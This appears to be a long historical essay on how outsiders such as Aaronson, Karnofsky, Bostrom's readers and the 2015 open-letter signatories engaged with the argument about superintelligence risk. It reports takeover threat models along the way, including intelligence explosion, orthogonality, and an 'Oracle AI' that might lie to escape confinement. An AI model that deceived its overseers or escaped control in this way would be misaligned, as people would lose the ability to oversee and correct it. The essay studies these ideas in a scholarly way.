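During the exchange Tallinn sent Karnofsky a link to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky's essay about how hard it is to word a wish so that taking it literally does no harm. Karnofsky had already read it and thought it applied to a machine that acts on the world but not to one that only reports. Tallinn replied that he was not well versed in the intricacies and hoped to put Karnofsky's arguments to Bostrom the following week.

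A link like this saves everyone time if the essay answers the objection. But an outsider told to read all of the Sequences before objecting was being asked to read more of them than most of LessWrong's own readers had.

Other critics had their motives questioned. In 2008 Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* in response to a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson allowed that superintelligent AI might exist in a century, but thought it less likely than many technical people supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or climate change. Hanson discussed the post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Aaronson on Singularity*. One commenter there called Aaronson's post "emotionally motivated" futurism. Another thought Aaronson had started from an understandable wish that Kurzweil's singularity would not happen yet,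 then added whatever reasons he could find.

The first commenter also complained that Aaronson had predicted a wait of centuries or more without justifying it. This criticism was fair, and Aaronson could have answered it by giving his reasons. The remark about his emotions was much harder to answer, because anyone who believed it could discount his reply as emotional too.

Rationalists also sometimes assumed that an objector had made a beginner's mistake. In a 2016 essay on AI risk, Lyle Cantor imagined his reader thinking that a machine clever enough to take over the world would realise that paperclips are a stupid use of it, and asked why the reader thought so. Rebecca Friedman, who had grown up on science fiction, did not think this and stopped reading there. In the comments on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Cantor told her that he had expected most readers to raise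 this objection, and conceded that telling people what they think may put them off. Some readers did think this way. Under an earlier post on the blog, *AI Persuasion Experiment*, one reader found it "violently counterintuitive" that a machine whose goal was to turn the universe into paperclips could count as intelligent.

In the same thread Dan Simon complained that whenever he asked what "intelligence" meant in the argument, people curtly told him that everyone knew. He compared this to a warning about yeti attacks, which makes sense only to people who already believe in yetis. But another commenter had defined intelligence as the ability to solve arbitrary problems quickly and efficiently, and a third objected that no machine could do that for truly arbitrary problems. Simon's question was reasonable, and rationalists themselves disagreed about the answer.

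### Scott Aaronson's years of contact

Aaronson works on the theory of quantum computing. He started a blog in 2005 and soon shared many readers with Yudkowsky and Hanson. In an interview with Filan (2023), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he said he had neither wholeheartedly endorsed the rationalists' view of AI nor dismissed it. He recorded a long video conversation with Yudkowsky and posted it in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where he apologised in case they had agreed too much.

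Aaronson gave his main reason for keeping his distance in a 2022 talk to students, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He was willing to suppose that a superintelligence might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be as powerless to stop it as chimpanzees are to stop us. He then asked, "What do you want me to do about it?" In his experience, a science needs experiments or rigorous mathematics to make progress, because researchers need one or the other to find out when they are wrong. AI risk research seemed to him to have neither. Without that correction, he thought, a group could easily end up working on whatever its leaders called important.

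His answer changed because researchers could now test safety measures on language models. In 2022 he took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He told Filan that he and Yudkowsky had "literally switched positions", since Yudkowsky now thought humanity was doomed while he himself thought the research was getting interesting. Filan pointed out that Yudkowsky still wanted people to try.

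Rationalists continued to question Aaronson after he had heard the argument and begun working on the problem. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published in March 2023, he described a trip to the Bay Area on which his rationalist friends repeatedly asked why he was not more frightened. When he asked whether they would rather he did something else, they said no, they loved what he was doing, but they wanted to know why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" as he did it.

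Aaronson was also pressed to put a number on the risk from AI. He had said he might accept a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this as his estimate of the risk, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was so low. Aaronson then gave an actual estimate, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

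Aaronson's explanations of his earlier reluctance differ from one account to the next. In *Book Review* (2019), he recalled that he had seen paperclip-maximising machines as a distraction from climate change, and that the community's "cultier aspects" had repelled him. He had since moved closer, partly because of progress in machine learning and some research papers on AI risk that he found interesting. His other two reasons were personal. Scott Alexander had defended him when feminist bloggers attacked one of his comments in 2014, and he admired Alexander's writing. Aaronson noted that the quarrel was not evidence about how likely dangerous AI was. A commenter said that such things were good reasons to join a social club, but that joining an intellectual movement required more substantial ones.

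In 2025 Aaronson gave another reason for holding back. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that around 2008 he had followed most of his fellow computer scientists, who thought the worry comically premature. He now wished he had changed his mind earlier. He had also begun recommending reading to others, and advised newcomers to start with the book because it answers the common objections. His accounts do not contradict one another, but he wrote them all after he had started to change his mind, so they may not accurately reflect what held him back at the time.

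### What a busy outsider owes

Rationalists asked outsiders to read the argument, to say which premise they rejected, and to change their priorities if they could not reject any. They often treated these as a single demand, although reading a good summary takes an afternoon and changing priorities could take up a whole career.

The case for reading the argument is that an afternoon is very little time to give to the question of whether everyone will die, and nobody can judge an argument without looking at it. However, many other people also predict catastrophe, and nobody has time to read them all. Most people can sensibly leave such questions to specialists, but this works badly if the specialists have not looked either, as Karnofsky suspected. The duty to read therefore falls mainly on specialists, people who give away other people's money, and anyone who intends to call the argument nonsense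 in public.

Critics can only be asked which premise they reject once the premises have been set out. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen reduced an essay by Vernor Vinge to three steps: people build computers as intelligent as themselves, the computers rapidly improve themselves, and the world changes beyond recognition. A critic who can identify the step they reject gives both sides a specific claim to discuss. Aaronson did not see clearly until 2023 that he rejected the orthogonality thesis in any form that matters in practice. He believes that learning usually improves people's goals as well as their abilities, and that a machine which mastered moral philosophy without ever questioning its goal of making paperclips would be possible but difficult to produce. He was due to debate this point with Soares in 2025.

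But a person can doubt a conclusion without rejecting any premise. Suppose a reader thinks Nielsen's first step is 60% likely, and each later step is 60% likely if the one before it comes true. She thinks every step is more likely than not, yet gives the conclusion only about a 22% chance. A person can also know that an argument is wrong before finding the mistake. Someone shown an algebraic proof that one equals two may not notice the hidden division by zero, but still knows that the conclusion is false. Anyone who says that the argument is false should be able to say where it fails, but a person who is only unconvinced hasn't claimed that it is false.

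The third demand is strongest when a person accepts the conclusion and could act on it. Tallinn's terminal patient would not put off treatment because he was busy. But the premises are about machines and do not establish what would help, so Aaronson could accept so much of the argument and still ask what he was supposed to do. In 2025 a commenter on his blog argued that people who ignored the subject in 2015 had lost little, because most useful safety research needs an actual AI to study. Aaronson agreed, and still stood by the question he had put to Yudkowsky's followers in 2008. He added that Yudkowsky had arguably made things worse, because his warnings drew the attention of people such as Elon Musk and Google's founders to AI and so contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. By 2025, however, Aaronson thought the requests had become straightforward: more regulation for safety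 and transparency, and more research.

An outsider therefore has no duty to rearrange his life until someone can tell him what to do and why it would work. The appeal to stakes tends to obscure this, because refusing any of the three demands looks irresponsible when the possible disaster is human extinction. High stakes are a good reason to spend an afternoon reading, but they do not make any of the premises more likely to be true.

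### The cost of taking the subject seriously

Outsiders also had reasons to keep away. In 2023 Aaronson asked himself whether he was just an academic conformist, afraid to endorse anything that sounded "weird or far-out or culty". He thought this unlikely, because he had published opinions far more likely to get him into trouble. But by his own later account he had followed his colleagues in 2008, so conformity was probably part of why he kept away.

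Karnofsky noticed in 2011 that many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit but few explicitly endorsed MIRI. The interview does not make clear whether they feared for their reputations or disagreed with MIRI. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

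In *Not the critic who counts*, Aaronson described SneerClub, a Reddit forum for mocking rationalists, whose regular targets included Yudkowsky, Hanson, Alexander and Aaronson himself. He had hoped that someone there would move past the jokes and ask whether minds vastly smarter than ours are possible and what they might want, but he found no one who did. As one of the forum's targets, he was not a neutral judge, and a commenter told him that mockery has its place and that criticism need not be useful to the person criticised.

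Aaronson wrote in reply that the thoughtful people in a field are so keen to talk to serious critics that the critics soon practically join it. This had happened to him with the rationalists. Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky likewise kept him among the rationalists for years, and the two were still debating in 2011, this time in person. An academic who wanted nothing to do with the community may have been safer joking about it than writing a careful reply.

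Even so, some academics responded in earnest. In *Singular Simplicity*, an article for engineers, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity wrong and warned that its boldness "pushes aside incredulity". Another philosopher, David Chalmers, addressed the subject in an academic paper, which Hanson discussed in *When Is "Soon"?* on Overcoming Bias. Friends of the community, however, could ignore the subject. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a later tally of bloggers, found five who wrote on other subjects and had stated no opinion on AI risk.

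### An experiment on reading

Scott Alexander tested the first demand in 2016. He asked readers of Slate Star Codex to read an essay and then rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. He used the last digit of their birth date to assign them either one of four essays on AI risk, including one of his own, or an unrelated essay on whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names from the essays. About half the participants also answered the questions before reading. In all, 92% read at least half of their essay.

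Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. The four essays on AI risk raised it significantly more than the unrelated one, but did not differ significantly from one another. When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. He also asked about separate steps in the argument, and before reading, people most doubted that a human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (4.8 out of 10) and that anyone would build a human-level AI before 2100 (5.7).

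The participants were volunteers who read Alexander's blog, so the result may not hold for other people. He had especially invited people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it stupid, but only about 2% of the participants had never heard of the debate, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. The 38% who knew only a little became 0.8 points more concerned, which he did not consider very different from the average.

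The blinding was also incomplete. Participants knew that Alexander was looking for persuasive essays about AI risk, and one commenter suggested that some had raised their scores out of politeness to a writer they liked. Alexander replied that readers of the unrelated essay kept asking what it had to do with AI. But their questions suggest they had noticed that nobody was trying to persuade them, and so had no reason to be polite.

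One commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, a loss of 35%. This makes the result after a month less certain, because people whom the essays had annoyed or bored may have been less likely to come back. The initial rise is unaffected, since Alexander measured it on a single day.

Half a point is a small gain from reading a long essay, and Alexander measured only what people said about their concern, so he could not tell whether anyone gave money or changed jobs. Another commenter searched the data and found four people who gave the maximum score to human-level AI arriving within the century, turning hostile and defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. One reader guessed that they trusted clever people to deal with the problem. Another imagined that they had decided nothing could be done and carried on with their day.

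## How did the argument reach a wider public in 2014 and 2015?

In April 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists complained in the press that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying the dangers of superintelligence. By August 2015 Bostrom had published a best-seller on the subject, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for research on safe AI, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had given $10 million to fund such research.

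### The article, the book and the endorsements

Hawking's co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Their article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine. It was online by 22 April, when a blogger quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*, and the British newspaper The Independent published it on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking*. Hawking and his co-authors repeated Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines. They also asked readers to imagine a message from an alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would just promise to leave the lights on, but that people were treating AI in roughly that way.

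The authors had closer ties to the people they praised than a newspaper reader would have guessed. They named four institutes that did serious research on the problem: MIRI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute in Boston. Moss (2014), in a notice on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Tegmark also led the Future of Life Institute.

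Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September. Musk promoted it on Twitter in early August. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes Musk's warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October Musk called AI "the biggest existential threat", a phrase that appears in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In December Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the new software that helped him communicate. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended the book, and told an audience in China that he could not understand people who did not see AI as a problem.

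These remarks were short and contained almost no argument, so anyone who wanted the reasoning had to look elsewhere. On LessWrong, the researcher Katja Grace led a weekly reading group on the book from September 2014. Its sixth session, on 21 October, covered how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Brundage (2015) summarises Bostrom's answer in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal Futures. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance".

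At first human programmers supply the effort, but Bostrom expects a "crossover point" after which most of it comes from the system itself. Suppose that from then on a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. If the difficulty stays the same, each doubling takes as long as the one before, and growth is exponential. But if every doubling also makes further improvement twice as hard, the added effort and difficulty cancel out, so the system gains the same amount each year and there is no explosion.

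Grace, who led the discussion of the book on LessWrong, doubted that the crossover would matter as much as Bostrom thought. This was a serious objection to one of the main steps in his argument. She looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when people put more effort into them, using funding as a rough measure of effort, and Brundage reports that she found surprisingly little.

### What Bostrom changed and what he kept

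The argument was mostly the one rationalists had been making in 2012. Bostrom kept the orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis and the paperclip example. From Yudkowsky he took the idea that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), GiveWell's report on whether donors should support work on the problem, credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with first making several of the arguments that GiveWell's staff found plausible. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia.

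Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought that a single project might get so far ahead of the others that its machine could shape the future to fit its goals. Hanson, who had disputed this since 2008, repeated his objection on his blog in July 2014.

Bostrom made this case as an Oxford philosopher writing for a university press, while MIRI had made much of its case on blogs and in papers it published itself. He was well aware of the difference, and told Khatchadourian, "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks." He thought academics had avoided the subject because they did not want to be taken for cranks too.

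He was also careful to hedge. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), a reader's post, begins with the preface, where Bostrom writes that many of his points are "probably wrong" and apologises for the number of times he has written "might" and "probably". He adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which points those are. MIRI's staff had hedged too, particularly about dates, but Bostrom did it throughout a whole book, with some exceptions. Near the end he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and he calls making AI safe the "essential task of our age".

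MIRI had concentrated on AI that improves its own code. Bostrom considered several other routes to superintelligence: copying a human brain into a computer, breeding or engineering cleverer people, connecting brains to machines, and linking people and computers in large networks. He concluded that AI was the most likely route, but the longer list made the argument harder to dismiss. A reader who was sure that nobody could program a mind from scratch still had to consider what would happen if someone copied one. Gillis (2018), in *Superintelligence*, an anarchist's review, credited the book with this point but rejected Bostrom's emphasis on keeping control of the new minds.

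When MIRI described the danger, it often asked for donations too, so a reader had to judge both the danger and the institute, as Karnofsky did in 2011. Bostrom did not ask for money in *Superintelligence*, so his readers could agree with him without forming any opinion of MIRI. But the book also left them with little to do. Brundage complained that the final chapters were abstract. For instance, Bostrom recommends that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but Brundage found little guidance on which technologies these were or how to do it.

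Bostrom predicted in the book that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would probably either have built one that could do everything else people can do or be very close to doing so. In April 2026 a blogger reviewing the book called this slightly inaccurate, because computers could by then interpret most ordinary language without having become generally intelligent. Language ability did come well before the rest, but in October 2026 people still disagreed about whether AI was close to doing everything else.

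### What readers took from the book

Brundage thought Bostrom had refuted what he called the "null hypothesis", the assumption that people could safely ignore the risks of superintelligence for now. But he still considered the speed of an intelligence explosion an open question, citing Hanson, Grace and Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher. Bengio suspected that AI research might run into a wall of complexity that also limits human intelligence. Computers might then become as clever as people but not vastly cleverer, though they would have quick access to much more knowledge.

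GiveWell recommended the book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing everything in it. Karnofsky, whose opinion of the cause was changing, also read it. Some of Bostrom's supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides, which helped start the environmental movement. Khatchadourian admired the clarity of much of Bostrom's book but found parts too speculative to take seriously, such as a passage about what would follow if an AI had an IQ of 6,455.

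Many AI researchers were hostile to the argument. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier, a technology writer at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the whole dispute was "really about religion". Lanier's remark is an outside argument, since it concerns the believers' motives and would apply equally if they were right.

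Newspaper readers often got a cruder version of the debate. Brundage noticed several articles that listed things AI could not yet do as a refutation of Musk and Gates. Bostrom had argued that people should start work on making superintelligence safe decades in advance because it might take that long, and had never claimed that superintelligence was close. The publicity also caused problems for the worried side. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to raise the profile of the risks had contributed to inaccurate reporting, which could lead to premature or harmful regulation.

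Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) argues against the "doom theory" but credits the book with doing more than any other to move concern about AI safety from "silly" to "serious".

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people attended, according to the Josef Korbel School of International Studies' *Korbel Professor Attends Innovative Conference*. They included AI researchers from universities and companies, lawyers, economists, and people who worked on AI safety. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fights. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015).

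Superintelligence was only part of the conference programme. One speaker discussed the effect of automation on jobs, but Bostrom gave a talk on safety research, and Musk joined a discussion of the intelligence explosion on the Sunday afternoon. In *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), Wired's reporter found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk had come to a meeting on a subject that used to belong to "obscure academics". A LessWrong member who posted *Slides online from The Future of AI* was delighted that concern about AI risk was "going mainstream".

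The open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), counted more than 70 early signatories. Russell signed, as did the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the main professional association for AI researchers. So did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. By the time AI Magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it had nearly 7,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later counted more than 8,000.

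The signatories agreed that research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" was "both important and timely", and that there was already useful work to do. They did not agree to any statement that superintelligence was likely, that it might kill everyone, or that preventing this deserved priority over other causes. Most of the research topics listed with the letter had nothing to do with superintelligence. They included liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, unemployment, and methods of proving that a program meets its specification. Near the end of the list, the drafters mentioned the intelligence explosion and MIRI's work, but also quoted a panel of AI researchers who had reported "overall skepticism" about the idea of an intelligence explosion.

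Bengio's case shows that a signatory did not necessarily accept Bostrom's conclusions. He signed, and before the end of the same month the magazine Popular Science published his doubts about the intelligence explosion. These positions were consistent, because someone who expects AI progress to stall can still want AI to work reliably before then.

GiveWell admitted that it did not know what the signatories thought they were supporting. If they wanted research on losing control of advanced AI, it reasoned, that was evidence that the problem was serious. If they had signed without thinking about the question, the people best placed to examine it were neglecting it, which was also a reason to invest in preparing for the risk. Expert support bears on whether the danger is real, and inattention bears on whether anyone has checked, so the reasoning is less circular than it looks. But it leaves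 out the possibility that some signatories had thought about losing control, found it far-fetched, and did not mention this because they thought the letter was otherwise sensible.

In May 2015 Scott Alexander argued that believers and sceptics wanted almost the same thing. Both thought that a few bright people should start on the early stages of the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. Krakovna (2015) repeated this for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* and concluded that there was less controversy than one might expect. But Alexander had chosen the researchers on his list because they had made strong statements in support of the worry, so the list could not show how common such views were. His summary also left out priority, since people who agree that a few researchers should work on a problem may still disagree about whether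 it matters more than malaria.

Bostrom saw a danger in such broad agreement. When Khatchadourian asked him about the growing interest in privacy, jobs and driverless cars, he said he feared these would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", but thought they might also help to build bridges.

### Musk's gift and the budgets of 2015

Musk gave his $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which announced the gift in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) and used it to offer research grants. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total. Khatchadourian took this response as a sign that researchers no longer mocked the subject. The response is weaker evidence that they were worried, since academics need grants and the topics were as broad as those in the letter. Open Philanthropy added money, and $1.5 million of Musk's gift went to a centre led by Bostrom.

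Musk's gift was very large for the field, at more than four times the combined annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In August 2015 GiveWell put each budget at about $1 million, based on the $1,237,557 that MIRI received in 2014 and the Oxford institute's 2013 budget of about $1 million. But NASA was spending four times as much as Musk's gift every year to look for dangerous asteroids and comets.

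Even with this money, it was unclear who would fund the work in the long run. Karnofsky reported that by 2016 Musk was putting his time and much of his funding into OpenAI, then a non-profit company, and that no other private donor had appeared who gave on a similar scale. Karnofsky still considered the cause highly neglected.

### Why the breakthrough came then

One explanation is that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* finally set the argument out well. Brundage observed that anyone studying it had previously had to use conference papers, essay collections and journalists' books, and he thought *Superintelligence* was clearer and more rigorous than any of them. This probably mattered to people who had to evaluate the argument carefully, such as GiveWell's staff. But the book can't explain the Hawking article, which appeared more than two months before it, and most of the letter's 8,000 signatories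 are unlikely to have read its 352 pages before signing.

Another partial explanation is that more famous people were now making the argument. Hawking, Musk and Gates could get into the news with a single sentence, and Musk could also pay for research. But eminent people had issued such warnings before. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and most AI researchers in the following decades gave the matter little thought. People had also worked to bring the famous names in. *The future of artificial intelligence*, an account from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, credits Tallinn with funding the Puerto Rico conference, which helped bring the leaders of the field together four years after he had failed to persuade Karnofsky.

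The third explanation is progress in AI. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AI researchers' association, convened a panel at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term effects of AI. Most of its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who helped organise it, told Khatchadourian that the attitude had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Six years later Horvitz and Selman both signed the open letter. In the meantime deep learning, a way of training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, had begun to work. In one standard test of recognising objects in photographs, Google's network made errors 4.8% of the time, compared with 5% for people. In November 2014 Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs, a month after Tomaso Poggio of MIT had predicted that describing the content of an image would take at least another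 twenty years of research.

Researchers often gave this reason. Russell said that almost all his colleagues had seen progress they did not expect, and Jesse Galef wrote in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) that rapid progress had made safety research timely. Still, comparing Asilomar with Puerto Rico exaggerates the change. The sceptical panel of 2009 had already agreed that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable, which is close to what the signatories of 2015 recommended. The book, the famous supporters and the prospect of funding had also arrived between the two meetings, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of deep learning.

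Better evidence is needed to separate these causes. Researchers could test the effect of exposition by giving people different versions of the argument without the authors' names. Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment came close to this. The four essays he tested had similar effects, which suggests that the quality of the writing matters less than writers hope, at least for readers who already know the subject. Researchers could test the effect of fame by giving everybody the same essay and attributing it to Hawking for some readers, to Yudkowsky for others, and to nobody for the rest. Weekly sales of *Superintelligence* before and after Musk's tweet would also help.

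The effect of deep learning would be easiest to see among AI researchers. If it changed their minds, those working on vision and speech, where the new methods succeeded first, should have become concerned earlier than colleagues in other branches, whether or not they had read Bostrom. If his book was responsible, its readers should have changed their minds more than non-readers in the same branch. The available evidence suggests that progress in AI explains the researchers' new interest better than the book does, and that the involvement of famous people explains most of the headlines.

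## Why did Holden Karnofsky reject the argument in 2012 and accept it by 2015?

Holden Karnofsky first heard about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In 2012 he advised donors not to give to MIRI. By 2016 he was calling work on the risks from AI an outstanding opportunity for philanthropists. He explained his reasons in writing at each stage, so his is the best-documented case of an outsider who engaged with the argument and changed his mind.

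Karnofsky never rejected the whole argument. Even in 2007 he accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that its goals would not necessarily be compatible with human values. In 2012 he disputed MIRI's account of how the danger would arise and its plan for dealing with it. By 2015 he had come to accept that the danger was real, and that experts' reason for ignoring it was not that they had a good answer.

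### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, told LessWrong readers why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. The post drew 1,277 comments, according to *Tool AI*, a summary of the dispute on the same site. For years Karnofsky had assumed that his doubts might come from ignorance. After long discussions with MIRI's supporters and other people who knew the subject, he concluded that nobody had answered his doubts. He admitted that he could not prove MIRI's work useless, because he found its arguments too vague to refute.

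Karnofsky first objected to Friendly AI itself. He imagined that MIRI had built a vastly superhuman agent and had what it considered an airtight argument that the agent's goal was Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance that switching the agent on would be disastrous at more than 90%.

Karnofsky compared the problem to cryptography, using a comment by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a code is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or a gap in their definition of security. He thought an AI could go wrong in more ways than a code. Programmers might express their values correctly and discover too late that the values themselves lead to catastrophe. They might also give a good goal to a machine with a faulty picture of the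 world, and not notice the fault until the machine had changed a great deal. MIRI held that even a small error in the goal would probably be fatal. Complicated plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and here there would be no second attempt.

Next he complained that MIRI had ignored a safer design, which he called tool AI. This was the advice-giving AI modelled on Google Maps that he had suggested to Tallinn in 2011. He thought MIRI was instead encouraging people to build agents, which would act on their own conclusions.

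His remaining objection was that MIRI's work would matter only if many uncertain things were true. AI would have to jump from specialised programs to general superintelligence, because otherwise the specialised programs might change the world so much that earlier theories of safety became useless. Engineers would also have to separate a machine's goals from its intelligence, which they often couldn't do in existing software. The programmers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, judged how intelligent it was by how helpful it was, so a successful AI project might produce something like Friendliness along the way. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

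He concluded that MIRI's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would make extinction more likely. He gave less weight to other common doubts, such as whether a superintelligence would bother to attack people. He wrote that humans would like to eradicate mosquitoes in many places but have not managed it, and might prefer to trade with them if they could. He would have found MIRI's case strong if doubts of this kind had been the only ones.

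### His judgement of the organisation

GiveWell normally recommended charities that repeated something known to work, such as distributing bed nets. MIRI was attempting something new, so Karnofsky had to judge whether its staff were likely to succeed.

Karnofsky was unimpressed by MIRI's endorsements. Supporters had mentioned Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either agreed with its specific views. Judging by their talks at the Singularity Summit, he thought they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from transparency and strong institutions.

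Karnofsky also doubted that MIRI's staff were as rational as they believed. He had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but he pointed out that someone can write good essays about basketball without being able to play it. He wanted to see profitable companies, important prizes or clear inventions, and MIRI had passed up chances to test itself in this way. He suspected that when outsiders disagreed, the staff blamed the outsiders' inferior rationality instead of re-examining their own arguments. The staff also seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, although their stated purpose was to develop a theory of Friendly AI.

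In 2009, thieves stole $118,803 from MIRI, equivalent to 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky thought the theft showed a serious failure of hiring or financial controls, and that MIRI had not explained it properly.

These are mostly outside arguments, and they bear more on whether to fund MIRI than on whether superintelligence is dangerous, since an institute with bad bookkeeping can still be right about the danger. Karnofsky treated the two questions separately. He considered existential risk a promising cause and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money into a fund for later use. He also offered to read an official reply from MIRI of up to 50,000 words.

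### What MIRI conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI since November 2011, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique. He told Karnofsky that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the others were mistaken but had not yet been answered in clear writing. He put the objection about tool AI in the second group.

In the comments he was harsher about MIRI than Karnofsky had been. He wrote that before September 2011 it had no strategic plan and no working donor database, and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. So few people watched its money that the thieves took it before anyone noticed. When he took over, he phoned MIRI's advisers, and most said that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Much of what he did next came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

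Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed about many of them and blamed "a gap in general rationality". He added that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. This supported Karnofsky's doubts about the institute, which was setting up a separate organisation to teach people to reason better.

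Muehlhauser also conceded that MIRI lacked impressive endorsements, and said it had not tried very hard to get them. But he rejected worldly success as a measure of rationality, arguing that the two are only weakly related and that inheriting a billion dollars would help a person succeed more than being rational would.

He agreed that an attempt to build a Friendly AI might well fail, and suggested more ways it could. But he thought not trying would be worse, because people would then almost certainly build an unfriendly one. This answer works only if there is no safer alternative, so it depends largely on whether Karnofsky was right about tools.

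Muehlhauser answered the complaint about uncertain steps by saying that MIRI was not betting on one particular future. It wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research would become useless because of later developments. He also denied that the case for such a team depended on a sudden takeoff. MIRI's position is easier to accept in this form because it is much less specific, but it also gives a donor less reason to think that MIRI's own theorems will ever be useful.

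Yudkowsky challenged the 90% estimate. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could already know that a hundred excellent checkers would miss something. He also denied that MIRI meant to rely on proof alone. A proof that a machine will keep its goal as it rewrites itself is useful only if the goal is good, and he thought most goals that sounded plausible at first would kill everyone.

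### Tools and agents, step by step

Karnofsky defined a tool and an agent by two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. He argued that in most software, programmers can write the calculation without any instruction to act on it.

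Karnofsky's tool would have no goal that a lie could serve. It therefore differed from what MIRI's researchers called an "Oracle AI", a machine with goals of its own that people lock up and question, and that might lie to get out. MIRI's supporters had often referred Karnofsky to Omohundro's work on AI drives, but Omohundro defined an AI as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world, and so assumed the point that Karnofsky disputed.

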